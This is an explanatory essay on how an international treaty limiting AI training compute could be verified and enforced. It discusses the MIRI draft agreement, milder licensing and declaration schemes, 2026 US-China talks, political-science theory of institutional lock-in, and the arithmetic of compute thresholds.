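# Verification and Enforcement in an International Agreement on AI Training Compute: Design Choices and Lock-in

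## What an agreement on training compute would contain

Under an international agreement on AI training compute, states would limit, license or declare the computing power that developers use to train AI systems. No such agreement exists, but researchers have published several proposals since 2023, a few of them drafted as treaties with numbered articles.

### Training compute and the case for regulating it

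A developer trains an AI system by repeatedly feeding data through a network of numerical parameters, measuring the error in the output and adjusting the parameters to reduce it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

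No single chip can do that much computation in a useful time. Drafters usually measure hardware capacity in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, an AI processor designed by NVIDIA. At a processing rate that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, one H100 would need about 96 years to train DeepSeek-V3, while two thousand would need two and a half weeks. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run, which requires much faster connections than inference, the running of a finished model. In practice, training a large model therefore requires thousands of expensive chips, fast networking, a lot of electricity and space to house the equipment.

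Compute attracts regulators because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", an earlier description cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023. An outsider can find a big data centre by its size and power draw, a supplier can refuse to sell chips, and an auditor can count them. The supply chain is also narrow. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs. China also has a domestic supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. Algorithms and data are harder to regulate, because anyone can copy a published training method for free and there is no standard way to measure the quality of a dataset.

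Compute is only a proxy for what worries the drafters, which is what a model can do. Nobody can reliably predict that before training the model. More compute tends to produce more capable models, but this is only an observed regularity, and the relationship changes as algorithms improve. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A fixed limit on compute alone therefore allows more capable models over time, even if everyone obeys it.

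### Rules, institution and means of checking

Any agreement on training compute has three parts. The first is a set of rules on what states and the companies under their jurisdiction may do. The second is an institution that applies and perhaps revises the rules, and settles doubtful cases. The third is the technical means of checking compliance, from satellite images to devices inside the chips. Negotiators can be strict in one part and lax in another, so the wording of a ban is a poor guide to how well the agreement would work.

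People often use "verification" to mean three different activities. Suppose a state declares a data centre to the institution and says that its chips only run finished models. Monitoring means collecting evidence of what happens there, for example by having inspectors read the power meters and record the traffic between chips. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the state complies. Enforcement is the response if it does not, such as a halt to chip deliveries or economic sanctions. An agreement can fail at any of these stages. The parties may disagree about what even excellent evidence proves, or they may agree that a violation took place and do nothing.

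None of this helps with data centres that a state has never declared. For those, drafters rely on national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools) and challenge inspections (short-notice visits that one party requests because it suspects another).

### The MIRI draft

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most complete draft agreement so far, by Scher and colleagues, in November 2025. The draft is meant to postpone artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to build it safely, which the drafters think may take decades. It is the running example here because it has an article for nearly every problem an agreement would have to solve.

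The central rule would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, allow those below 10²² FLOP without oversight, and require approval for those in between. To seek approval, a developer would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute required. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors from either country could refuse approval. Once training had begun, the institution could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

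An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body run the agreement. The Council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus. It sets the budget, approves challenge inspections, and appoints and can recall the technical body's Director-General. The technical body, which is under the Council, tracks chips, reviews research and proposes changes to definitions and thresholds. Each Council member can veto its decisions. Other states may join the coalition but cannot vote on amendments. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects who has power over AI today and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties must consent.

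Most of the checking depends on what the draft calls chip consolidation. Within 120 days, each party finds every cluster of chips on its territory with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The party brings these chips into declared facilities and gives the technical body a register of their types, quantities and locations, updated at least every 90 days. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The technical body also tracks new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any production it cannot track must stop. Inspectors, cameras, power measurements and on-chip mechanisms then provide evidence of what the chips are doing. If that evidence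 is not good enough, the operator must switch the chips off.

Scher and colleagues justify the disruption of consolidating chips by arguing that inspectors cannot check chips they have not located. Remote methods might one day make consolidation unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues consider current chips too insecure for such methods.

The research restrictions are the most unusual part of the draft. They are included because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually suffice for dangerous training, and no inspectorate could monitor those. Parties would therefore restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, on more efficient AI chips and on how to manufacture them. The technical body would class each restricted activity as "controlled",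 meaning that it reviews the work, or "banned", meaning that nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. Verification would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and the small number of people with the relevant skills, which the drafters put in the thousands or tens of thousands. This looks like the weakest part of the scheme, because an idea leaves no trace comparable to the power use of an undeclared data centre.

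The remaining articles cover revision, withdrawal and violations, to which the possible responses range from sanctions to targeted military strikes. An appendix outlines a gradual route to the full agreement, offered as one hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and start tracking their own chips. Next they would open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits while testing verification methods together, before bringing the full agreement into force.

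Scher and colleagues are frank about the price. By their own account the agreement would

- forgo beneficial AI capabilities;
- open some paths to authoritarian abuse, since it centralises AI hardware and tracks researchers (they think that the current course carries more of this risk);
- give up the American lead in AI;
- risk leaks of sensitive information through verification;
- impose costs on industry and financial markets.

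The drafters also concede that the agreement might fail. A state could run a covert project or stay outside the coalition, and a shift to AI methods that need little compute would undercut the whole approach. Because the draft leaves the chips in existence, a state that broke away might need little time to build what the others had forgone. Whether the agreement is worth its burdens depends on the premise that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. The paper outlines this premise but does not fully defend it. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower than the drafters do will find the burdens absurd, but might still want some of the mechanisms for a milder agreement.

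### Milder agreements

One such agreement is the licensing treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose at the end of their review. Under this "conditional AI safety treaty", developers may train models above a compute threshold as long as they pass audits. Government AI safety institutes, such as the one in the United Kingdom, would set the threshold and examine each model at intervals during its development. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause the work. Accredited private auditors would review the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use, and verification would draw on customs data, remote sensing and inspections. The proposal contains no fixed ceiling, no consolidation of chips and no ban on research. However, its audits would be much harder to carry out than inspections under the MIRI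 ceiling, which require an inspector to count operations. An institute would have to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that evaluations are not yet enough to certify that a system is safe.

A declaration pact, the mildest version, would demand even less. States would tell one another about large training runs and the data centres used for them, without limiting either. The second stage of MIRI's gradual route comes close to this. The United States and China would give notice of major runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, covering each system's purpose, the hardware it runs on, and the location and capacity of data centres. The only possible violation would be a false or missing declaration. But to catch one, the parties would still have to look for undeclared compute, which is one of the hardest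 problems for the strictest version too.

Other proposals differ mainly in their legal form. Some in Scholefield and colleagues' review would use a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and then set specific duties through later protocols, as they did for climate change. Others would have an international body certify countries against common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Several would reserve the largest training runs for a single international laboratory. Some would build on voluntary codes and existing forums, on the view that any treaty is out of reach for now.

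### Where politics stands

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from the two statements that commit the governments to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the channel. The quoted passages contain no limit on training, no duty to declare anything and no verification.

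Later meetings added little on that point. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Competition over hardware continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, records Beijing's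 objections.

Even the incident channel needs rules that do not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

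Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, had reached a similar view before the dialogue began. In March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that enforceable agreements are "politically untenable for both countries at present". They argued that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. The second point applies directly to the MIRI draft, which lets foreign inspectors see the training code and lets the technical body demand copies of the model. The two governments' announcements in the autumn do not test the argument, because neither government agreed to any verification.

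Wilkinson and colleagues still see a use for the drafts. They expect that a serious AI crisis could suddenly make agreement possible, and they urge governments to have treaty texts ready for that moment. If they are right, negotiators may adopt a first agreement in a hurry, from whatever texts are available. Its threshold, council seats and inspection rights could then outlast the emergency, because states, companies and inspectors would adapt to them until the burden of switching to something better was more than the parties would accept. This is an inference from theory and the history of other treaties, since there is no compute agreement to observe. It raises the question, for each part of such an agreement, of which initial choices would be hard to change later.

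## How early institutional choices become hard to reverse

The theory behind that inference comes from historical institutionalism, a school of political science that explains political outcomes by how institutions develop over time. Its scholars use "institution" for any fairly durable set of rules, norms or procedures that structures behaviour, which includes both treaties and an inspectorate's working routines. Most of their cases are domestic, such as welfare states and party systems. Solingen and Wan (2016) observe in *Critical junctures, developmental pathways, and incremental change in security institutions* that research on international security has largely not used this approach. Applying it to a compute agreement is therefore more speculative than applying it to pensions.

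### Two meanings of path dependence

The school's central term is path dependence. The historian William Sewell uses it broadly, to mean that earlier events affect the possible outcomes of later ones. The political scientist Margaret Levi uses it only for cases where a country or region has started down a track and "the costs of reversal are very high". She prefers comparing it to a tree rather than a path. Climbers can move from one branch to another, and must if theirs dies, but they tend to follow the one they started on.

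In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) adopts Levi's definition of path dependence over Sewell's because he wants different processes to have separate names. Sewell's definition includes cases where a path matters because it provokes a reaction in another direction. Suppose a compute inspectorate leaks a company's secrets and the parties abolish it in anger. Sewell's definition covers this case because the leak shaped what followed, even though nothing about the inspectorate had become hard to reverse. Pierson limits path dependence to processes with increasing returns, in which each step down a path makes another step in the same direction more likely because the benefits of staying grow relative to those of the alternatives.

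Pierson takes the idea from economics, where Brian Arthur had used it to study competing technologies. Arthur lists four properties of these processes. Nobody can predict the outcome at the start, because early events are partly random and have large effects. The process also becomes less flexible, so a subsidy that would have tipped the choice between two technologies early on may achieve nothing later. Small early events influence later choices, so they do not cancel out as random noise usually does. Finally, the option that wins may yield less in the long run than one that lost, but it can also be the best one available, in which case there is little reason to regret that it is hard to change.

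### The urn

Pierson illustrates the logic with a Polya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. A hundred trials would probably end with a hundred different shares of red, but within each trial the share settles down because later draws change it very little.

Suppose the first three draws are all red, which happens in one trial out of four (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4). The urn now holds four red balls and one black, so red has 80 per cent. That is also its expected final share. The next draw is red with probability 4/5, which raises the share to 5/6, and black with probability 1/5, which lowers it to 4/6. The average of the two is

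4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5,

and the same reasoning applies to every later draw. Three draws have therefore moved the expected final share of red from 50 to 80 per cent. If the urn had started with fifty balls of each colour, the same three draws would have left 53 red balls out of 103, and the expected share would have risen only to 51.5 per cent. Even in the small urn the early run does not settle everything. If the urn is very large, black still ends up in the majority about one time in sixteen.

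The urn leaves out most of what happens in a negotiation. Draws are random, whereas states choose a threshold for reasons, and some states have more influence than others. Treaties face withdrawals, new technologies and wars, but no one can remove balls from the urn, add a third colour or discard the urn. Neither colour is better, so the model cannot show an inefficient result. Pierson adds that models with only two possible end states probably come closer to many real processes. The urn does show that timing alone can make a large difference, provided that something in the real institution corresponds to the extra ball.

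### What makes returns increase

Arthur identified four conditions that make early technology choices hard to reverse. The economic historian Douglass North argued that all four also apply to institutions, and Pierson builds on North's work. Existing verification bodies provide an example of each condition, but extending these examples to a compute inspectorate is an inference.

High set-up costs give existing systems an advantage. The monitoring system designed for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 321 stations, which detect seismic waves, sound and radioactive particles. A government that preferred another design would have to finance a second network while the first still worked. Pierson argues that existing investments have this advantage even if past spending is ignored, because they go on producing benefits, while a replacement needs a lot of new money before it produces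 any. Chip consolidation in the MIRI draft would be an investment of this kind. Once owners had moved their chips into declared facilities, verification methods that relied on those facilities would have an advantage over methods that did not.

Learning also makes early choices hard to reverse. Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, compare a plant's accounts with their own measurements, and they learn with experience which discrepancies are ordinary at that plant. Some of this skill would be useless under a different method. Similarly, some of what compute inspectors learned from years of interpreting the power use of training runs would be useless if the method changed.

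Coordination effects arise when an arrangement becomes more useful to each participant as others adopt it. Exporters of nuclear equipment generally require the buyer to accept IAEA safeguards, so the inspections serve trade as well as arms control, and replacing them would mean rewriting export rules too. Such arrangements can last a long time. The standard railway gauge is still in use, although none of the equipment originally built for it in the early nineteenth century is, as EH.Net's article *Path Dependence* explains. Railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so new equipment has to fit what is already there. Chips wear out much faster than rails, but if inspectors' equipment could read only one kind of on-chip mechanism, each new generation of chips would have to include it, and the standard could remain in use after all the chips it was designed for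 were gone.

Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. A chemical company that expects most countries to join has a reason to press its own government to join, and if enough companies do so, the expectation comes true. A chip manufacturer that expected one verification standard to prevail would likewise design for that standard early.

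### Why politics may be harder to reverse than markets

Pierson argues that these effects are especially common in politics. Unlike an employee with a bad boss, who can look for another job, a party dissatisfied with an inspectorate cannot replace it alone, because what it gets depends on what the other parties do. Once states have organised themselves around one body, few will accept the burden of organising again. As evidence that organisations last, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on 58 American voluntary associations, most of which had at some time enrolled more than one per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above one per cent for at least fifty years. This shows that many of the associations lasted but not why, since a club may last simply because people still want what it provides.

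Political rules also bind those who dislike them. A company that opposed compute inspections would still have to hire compliance staff and adapt its data centres, and it could then lose some of that investment if the rules changed. Authority can also make early choices hard to reverse, because people who hold it can change the rules to get more of it. Pierson treats this separately from Arthur's four conditions. In the MIRI Council, the United States and China could use their control over amendments to preserve their initial position.

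In politics, it is also hard to tell what is working. A firm with a bad product loses money, but an inspectorate has no comparable measure of failure. Ten years without a dangerous AI system might mean that the inspections had worked or that there had been nothing to find. Pierson points out that people in such situations tend to accept evidence that confirms their existing view and filter out the rest, so officials on both sides could take the same ten years as support for what they already believed.

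Three further features make it hard to leave a bad path. First, political institutions seldom face competitors that would take over their work if they performed badly, and the inspectorate would have none. Second, politicians have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on a pension problem that somebody else would face in 2010. A government that replaced an outdated verification system would likewise bear the burden at once and leave most of the benefit to its successors. Third, designers often deliberately make rules hard to change, to bind their rivals or to make their own promises credible. The consensus rule in the MIRI Council would make change hard whatever its purpose.

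Pierson allows for exceptions. The British government managed a shift to the metric system that a market could hardly have produced, because switching took little effort and the main difficulty was getting everyone to do it together. A new reporting format for chip registers might be a similar change, but replacing security hardware in several million chips would not be.

### Critical junctures

Increasing returns help explain why a choice lasts. To explain how people came to make it, historical institutionalists look for a critical juncture, a short period when the usual constraints loosen and several outcomes are possible. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, complain that scholars often treat junctures as "bookends, or a deus ex machina" in otherwise careful histories. Scholars can guard against this by asking which alternatives people had at the time and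 what would probably have followed from them.

The AI crisis that Wilkinson and colleagues expect might be a critical juncture, but only if it leaves governments a choice between institutions. They would have no such choice if Washington and Beijing could agree on only one text. A choice can also have lasting effects without a crisis. Pierson stresses that small events can have large consequences if they come at the right time. For example, a technical committee's decision about how to count chips might influence the later agreement more than the summit that launched it.

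Lock-in would begin when states start building facilities, training inspectors and writing national laws, rather than when they sign the agreement. Until then, they could still change course fairly easily, as long as the amendment rules allowed it.

### Change under stable rules

Much institutional change happens gradually, between critical junctures. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, cite the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. Instead, governments of different parties cut its powers, introduced members appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones. Over time, the formerly aristocratic chamber became a significant defender of civil liberties.

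Mahoney and Thelen argue that institutions distribute resources, so somebody always has a reason to contest them. In their view, an arrangement stays stable only if its supporters keep mobilising on its behalf. Rules can never be precise enough for every situation, and the people who apply them are often not the people who wrote them, so an institution can change even when the text stays the same. The form this change takes depends on how easily defenders can veto it and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules. The last column below applies this scheme to a compute agreement and is hypothetical.

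| Form of change | What happens | Where Mahoney and Thelen expect it | Possible case in a compute agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Weak vetoes, little discretion | Parties drop the compute threshold and license models by tested ability |
| Layering | New rules join old ones | Strong vetoes, little discretion | Parties keep the training rules and add a duty to report large-scale inference |
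| Drift | Old rules stay while circumstances change their effect | Strong vetoes, much discretion | A fixed threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve |
| Conversion | People put old rules to a new purpose | Weak vetoes, much discretion | Governments use the chip register to enforce export controls |

European public pensions changed through layering, in which new arrangements are added alongside old ones. Social Democrats could stop conservatives from dismantling the public schemes but not from adding voluntary private ones. Conversion, in which existing rules are put to new uses, can produce large changes from very little text. For example, American lawmakers and judges based both labour rights and civil rights legislation on a single clause of the Constitution about regulating commerce.

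Drift, in which a rule stays the same while its effect changes, may be the form that matters most for compute. In Japan, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party helped itself stay in power by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities, which changed the value of a vote without changing the electoral rules. A compute threshold could drift much faster. If better algorithms continued to bring a threefold gain each year, then three years after signature a developer at the limit could train a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much compute. The agreement could therefore lose much of its effect even if its text was locked in. The threshold fits the scheme imperfectly, because a fixed number leaves little room for discretion. But a veto on updating the number would be enough to produce drift, since algorithms improve whether or not officials use their discretion.

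Capoccia thinks that theories of gradual change make institutions look too malleable. In *When do institutions “bite”?* he identifies two ways in which institutions can resist pressure from below. One is to entrench the categories in which people think, so that others disapprove of anyone who reinterprets the rules. If engineers, lawyers and inspectors had all learned to sort computing into "training" and "inference", an operator who proposed a third category would have to persuade all of them. The other is to control the timing of reform. Officeholders who decide when a proposal comes up can wait until the public has lost interest and the coalition behind it has dissolved. A Council with the power to schedule reviews of a compute agreement could block changes this way without voting against them.

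### Several institutions at once

A compute agreement would also exist alongside other arrangements, including export controls, national licensing laws and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions in one field a regime complex. Nuclear non-proliferation had a handful of international institutions in the 1970s and now has more than fifty.

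Early choices can affect how such a complex grows. If one body has recognised authority, or the bodies have clearly separate tasks, dissatisfied states mostly have to bargain within the existing arrangement. Otherwise they can take the matter to a friendlier forum or found a rival. Each rival weakens the original body's authority and makes the next departure easier. It also makes it harder to return to common rules, since more institutions have to agree and states with an alternative have less reason to compromise. This is a reactive sequence, a chain in which each event is a response to the one before. It differs from the urn because the first institution loses authority over time, even as the fragmentation becomes steadily harder to undo.

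Some scholars expect overlapping institutions to settle their overlaps by deferring to one another or dividing the work, while others find that unclear authority at the start leads to more fragmentation. Fragmentation is a concern for the MIRI draft because states without a vote on amendments would have a reason to set up a competing agreement.

### Objections

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the power and security of states, would doubt that early institutional choices restrain a great power. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after thirty years, because it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited. Pierson gives this view some support. He argues that competition rarely corrects political institutions, but says models of competition may be useful in international relations.

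The best reply to the realist objection is that lock-in can make an agreement hard to leave without making it impossible. The missile treaty relied on national technical means for verification, so there was no inspectorate to dismantle and no civilian industry that had reorganised around one. Countries leaving a compute agreement with consolidated chips and tracked factories would have more to undo. Even so, the objection is strong for the two leading powers, the United States and China, which lock-in would probably bind less tightly than companies and smaller states.

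Rational-design theorists instead hold that states shape institutions to solve particular problems and keep them for as long as they serve their interests, so a stable institution may only indicate stable interests. Rational design belongs to the rational-choice school, which according to Thelen (1999), in *Historical Institutionalism in Comparative Politics*, has more in common with historical institutionalism than people usually assume. The rational-choice school emphasises how institutions coordinate behaviour, while historical institutionalism emphasises how they emerge. A passage published by E-International Relations contrasts rational-choice models, in which sunk costs do not matter to a choice between two options, with historical institutionalism, in which people judge a change by what they would gain or lose relative to past arrangements.

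Pierson responds that an institution may be useful without having been created for that reason. It may have started by accident, or for reasons that have since disappeared, and the only way to know is to examine its history. Institutions can also create interests. A chip company that had rebuilt its production around one inspection standard would have an interest in keeping it, but that interest would not explain why negotiators chose the standard. To separate the two accounts, a historian has to establish which interests existed before the choice and which developed afterwards.

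The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that it makes little sense to call a result a mistake if people chose as well as they could with what they knew. They add that if a better option was recognisable, investors would usually have backed it. Pierson replies that the second argument does not apply to politics, because nobody can patent a political institution and collect the long-term gains. He accepts much of the first argument for policy. Advice to negotiators is useful only if it identifies a better choice they could recognise in advance.

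Some institutions also last without increasing returns. Britain and France still hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council that they received in 1945, although Germany and Japan, which have none, now have larger economies. Learning and investment are not needed to explain this, because any permanent member has been able to veto amendments to the UN Charter from the start. Pierson acknowledges that not all of political life is subject to increasing returns, and he treats rules designed to resist change as a separate obstacle that adds to the effect of those returns. A claim of lock-in therefore requires evidence that use of the arrangement made it harder to replace, not just that it lasted a long time.

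### A test for lock-in

The objections suggest three questions to ask about any early choice in a treaty.

1. Was another choice feasible at the start?
2. Did use of the arrangement raise the cost of switching?
3. Did the arrangement outlast the interests that produced it?

An early decision explains little if no other choice was feasible, because power or necessity then explains the outcome. The evidence that other choices were feasible is a record of alternatives that the parties seriously considered and could have accepted. The evidence that the decision became hard to reverse is equipment, skills, contracts and laws that people built around the arrangement and would have to replace. If the interests that first supported the arrangement are still there, it may persist because it still suits the parties, and whether it is locked in remains undecided.

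Railway gauge became hard to change as investment accumulated. Early builders could have chosen another width, and some did, but each new line made a change more expensive, and the gauge has outlived everyone who had a stake in the first locomotives. The permanent seats on the UN Security Council are as hard to change as anything in international politics, but the obstacle is a rule, the veto that has protected them from the beginning. A negotiator who wanted to avoid the same result would have to change the amendment procedure, because slowing investment in equipment would not help.

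Draft compute agreements and competing proposals give some idea of which alternatives are feasible, and the hardware and institutions they call for allow a rough estimate of switching costs. The third question cannot be answered until an agreement has existed for years, so evidence on it has to come from older treaties.

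## The compute threshold and the hardware it covers

Every version of a compute agreement sets a numerical threshold. In a ban it is the ceiling, in a licensing treaty it is the level at which audits begin, and in a declaration pact it is the level at which training runs must be reported. No term in the agreement is easier to change on paper, but how easy it is to change in practice depends on what the threshold counts and how much governments, firms and inspectors have built around it.

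### What a threshold can count

A threshold can apply to a training run or to hardware. For runs, drafters count total training FLOP, and some add a separate limit on post-training, which is further training of an existing model. For hardware, they count processing speed in FLOP per second or the number of chips in a cluster. The two hardware measures are nearly the same, since Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent, a unit for counting chips, as a speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second.

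*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds numerical thresholds in four: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The other four focus on verification and do not specify a numerical threshold.

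| Threshold | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Ban on post-training above | – | 10²³ FLOP | – | – |
| Licence or monitoring for runs above | – | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ban on clusters above | – | – | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Licence or monitoring for clusters above | – | 16 H100-equivalents | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

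The figures in the MIRI draft's column match the text of the draft. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for any later modification that makes a model more capable, however little compute it takes.

The ceilings on training differ by a factor of a thousand. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that renting chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. At that price per FLOP, the lowest ceiling would stop runs costing more than about $700,000, and the highest would stop only those costing more than about $700 million.

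Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They set the ceiling slightly below the compute used to train recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. They do not expect current algorithms to produce dangerous abilities at that level, and it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. The lower limit on post-training is meant for older models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Nobody can recall those files, but limiting post-training to 10²³ FLOP would at least rule out large modifications.

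A compute threshold also needs a definition of a single operation. AI chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, about twice as fast, with less precise 8-bit numbers, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation should count as half. The MIRI draft would rule this out by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher.

It is harder to say where a training run begins and ends. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance apply to pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually takes only about one per cent as much compute. They wrote this shortly before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which owe much of their ability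 to later training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that public data on post-training compute is still too sparse to work out a trend. A treaty that copied the 2024 advice might leave out much of the compute that now makes models capable.

### From run size to cluster size

An inspector can count the chips in a building, but not the operations in a run that nobody has declared. The limit on clusters therefore has to support the limit on runs. The time a run takes is

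T = C / (n × r × u),

where C is the training compute, n the number of chips, r the peak speed of each chip and u the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run actually achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. Sixteen need about five years.

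| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 9.5 months |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, which shortens the time 16 chips need to two years for 10²⁴ FLOP and 7.3 days for 10²². They describe the two-year run as somewhat impractical for a violator, which seems fair, though a patient government could wait that long. Their hardware limit does not enforce the 10²² level, because anyone with an unregistered 16-chip cluster could cross it in about a week.

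The same arithmetic shows a practical difference between two proposals that look alike in the first table. Miotti and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and so would Aguirre. But the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow, equal to about 10,000 H100s, would need nearly eight years to reach that limit, so the limit would rarely matter. Aguirre would allow a cluster ten times as fast, which would reach it in nine and a half months, so under his proposal somebody would have to check the runs themselves.

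### The case for compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's error on its training task, this error correlates with the model's abilities, and the abilities correlate with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They still prefer compute because the alternatives are worse in practice. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the model's design and the amount of data, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer who evades the limit by using less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A test of abilities has to wait until the model exists, and a developer may be able to lower the score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable.

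They conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter. Crossing it should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should decide which safeguards the developer needs. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, but the provider may show that it does not.

Much more depends on the threshold in the MIRI draft, which makes any training run above it illegal. Heim and Koessler disagree with MIRI mostly about which mistakes are worse. When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some testing and paperwork, whereas a ban deprives everyone of the model. Someone who thinks that one missed model could be fatal will accept a ban on many harmless ones. A crude filter is good enough for the licensing treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, provided the audits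 behind it work.

### How a fixed ceiling loses its meaning

Suppose that on the day of signature a certain capability would take k times the permitted compute. If better algorithms and data cut the requirement by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes k/gᵗ times the permitted compute. The capability fits under the ceiling once gᵗ equals k, so

t = ln k / ln g.

For k = 10, this gives 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if g is 6, and 0.6 years if g is 60. All three values of g come from published estimates.

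The lowest of these estimates, which Scher and colleagues use, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, and covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then looked at three families of Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute adds by itself. They attributed gains beyond that to better algorithms. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, but results differed so much across the three families that the range runs from 1 to 50.

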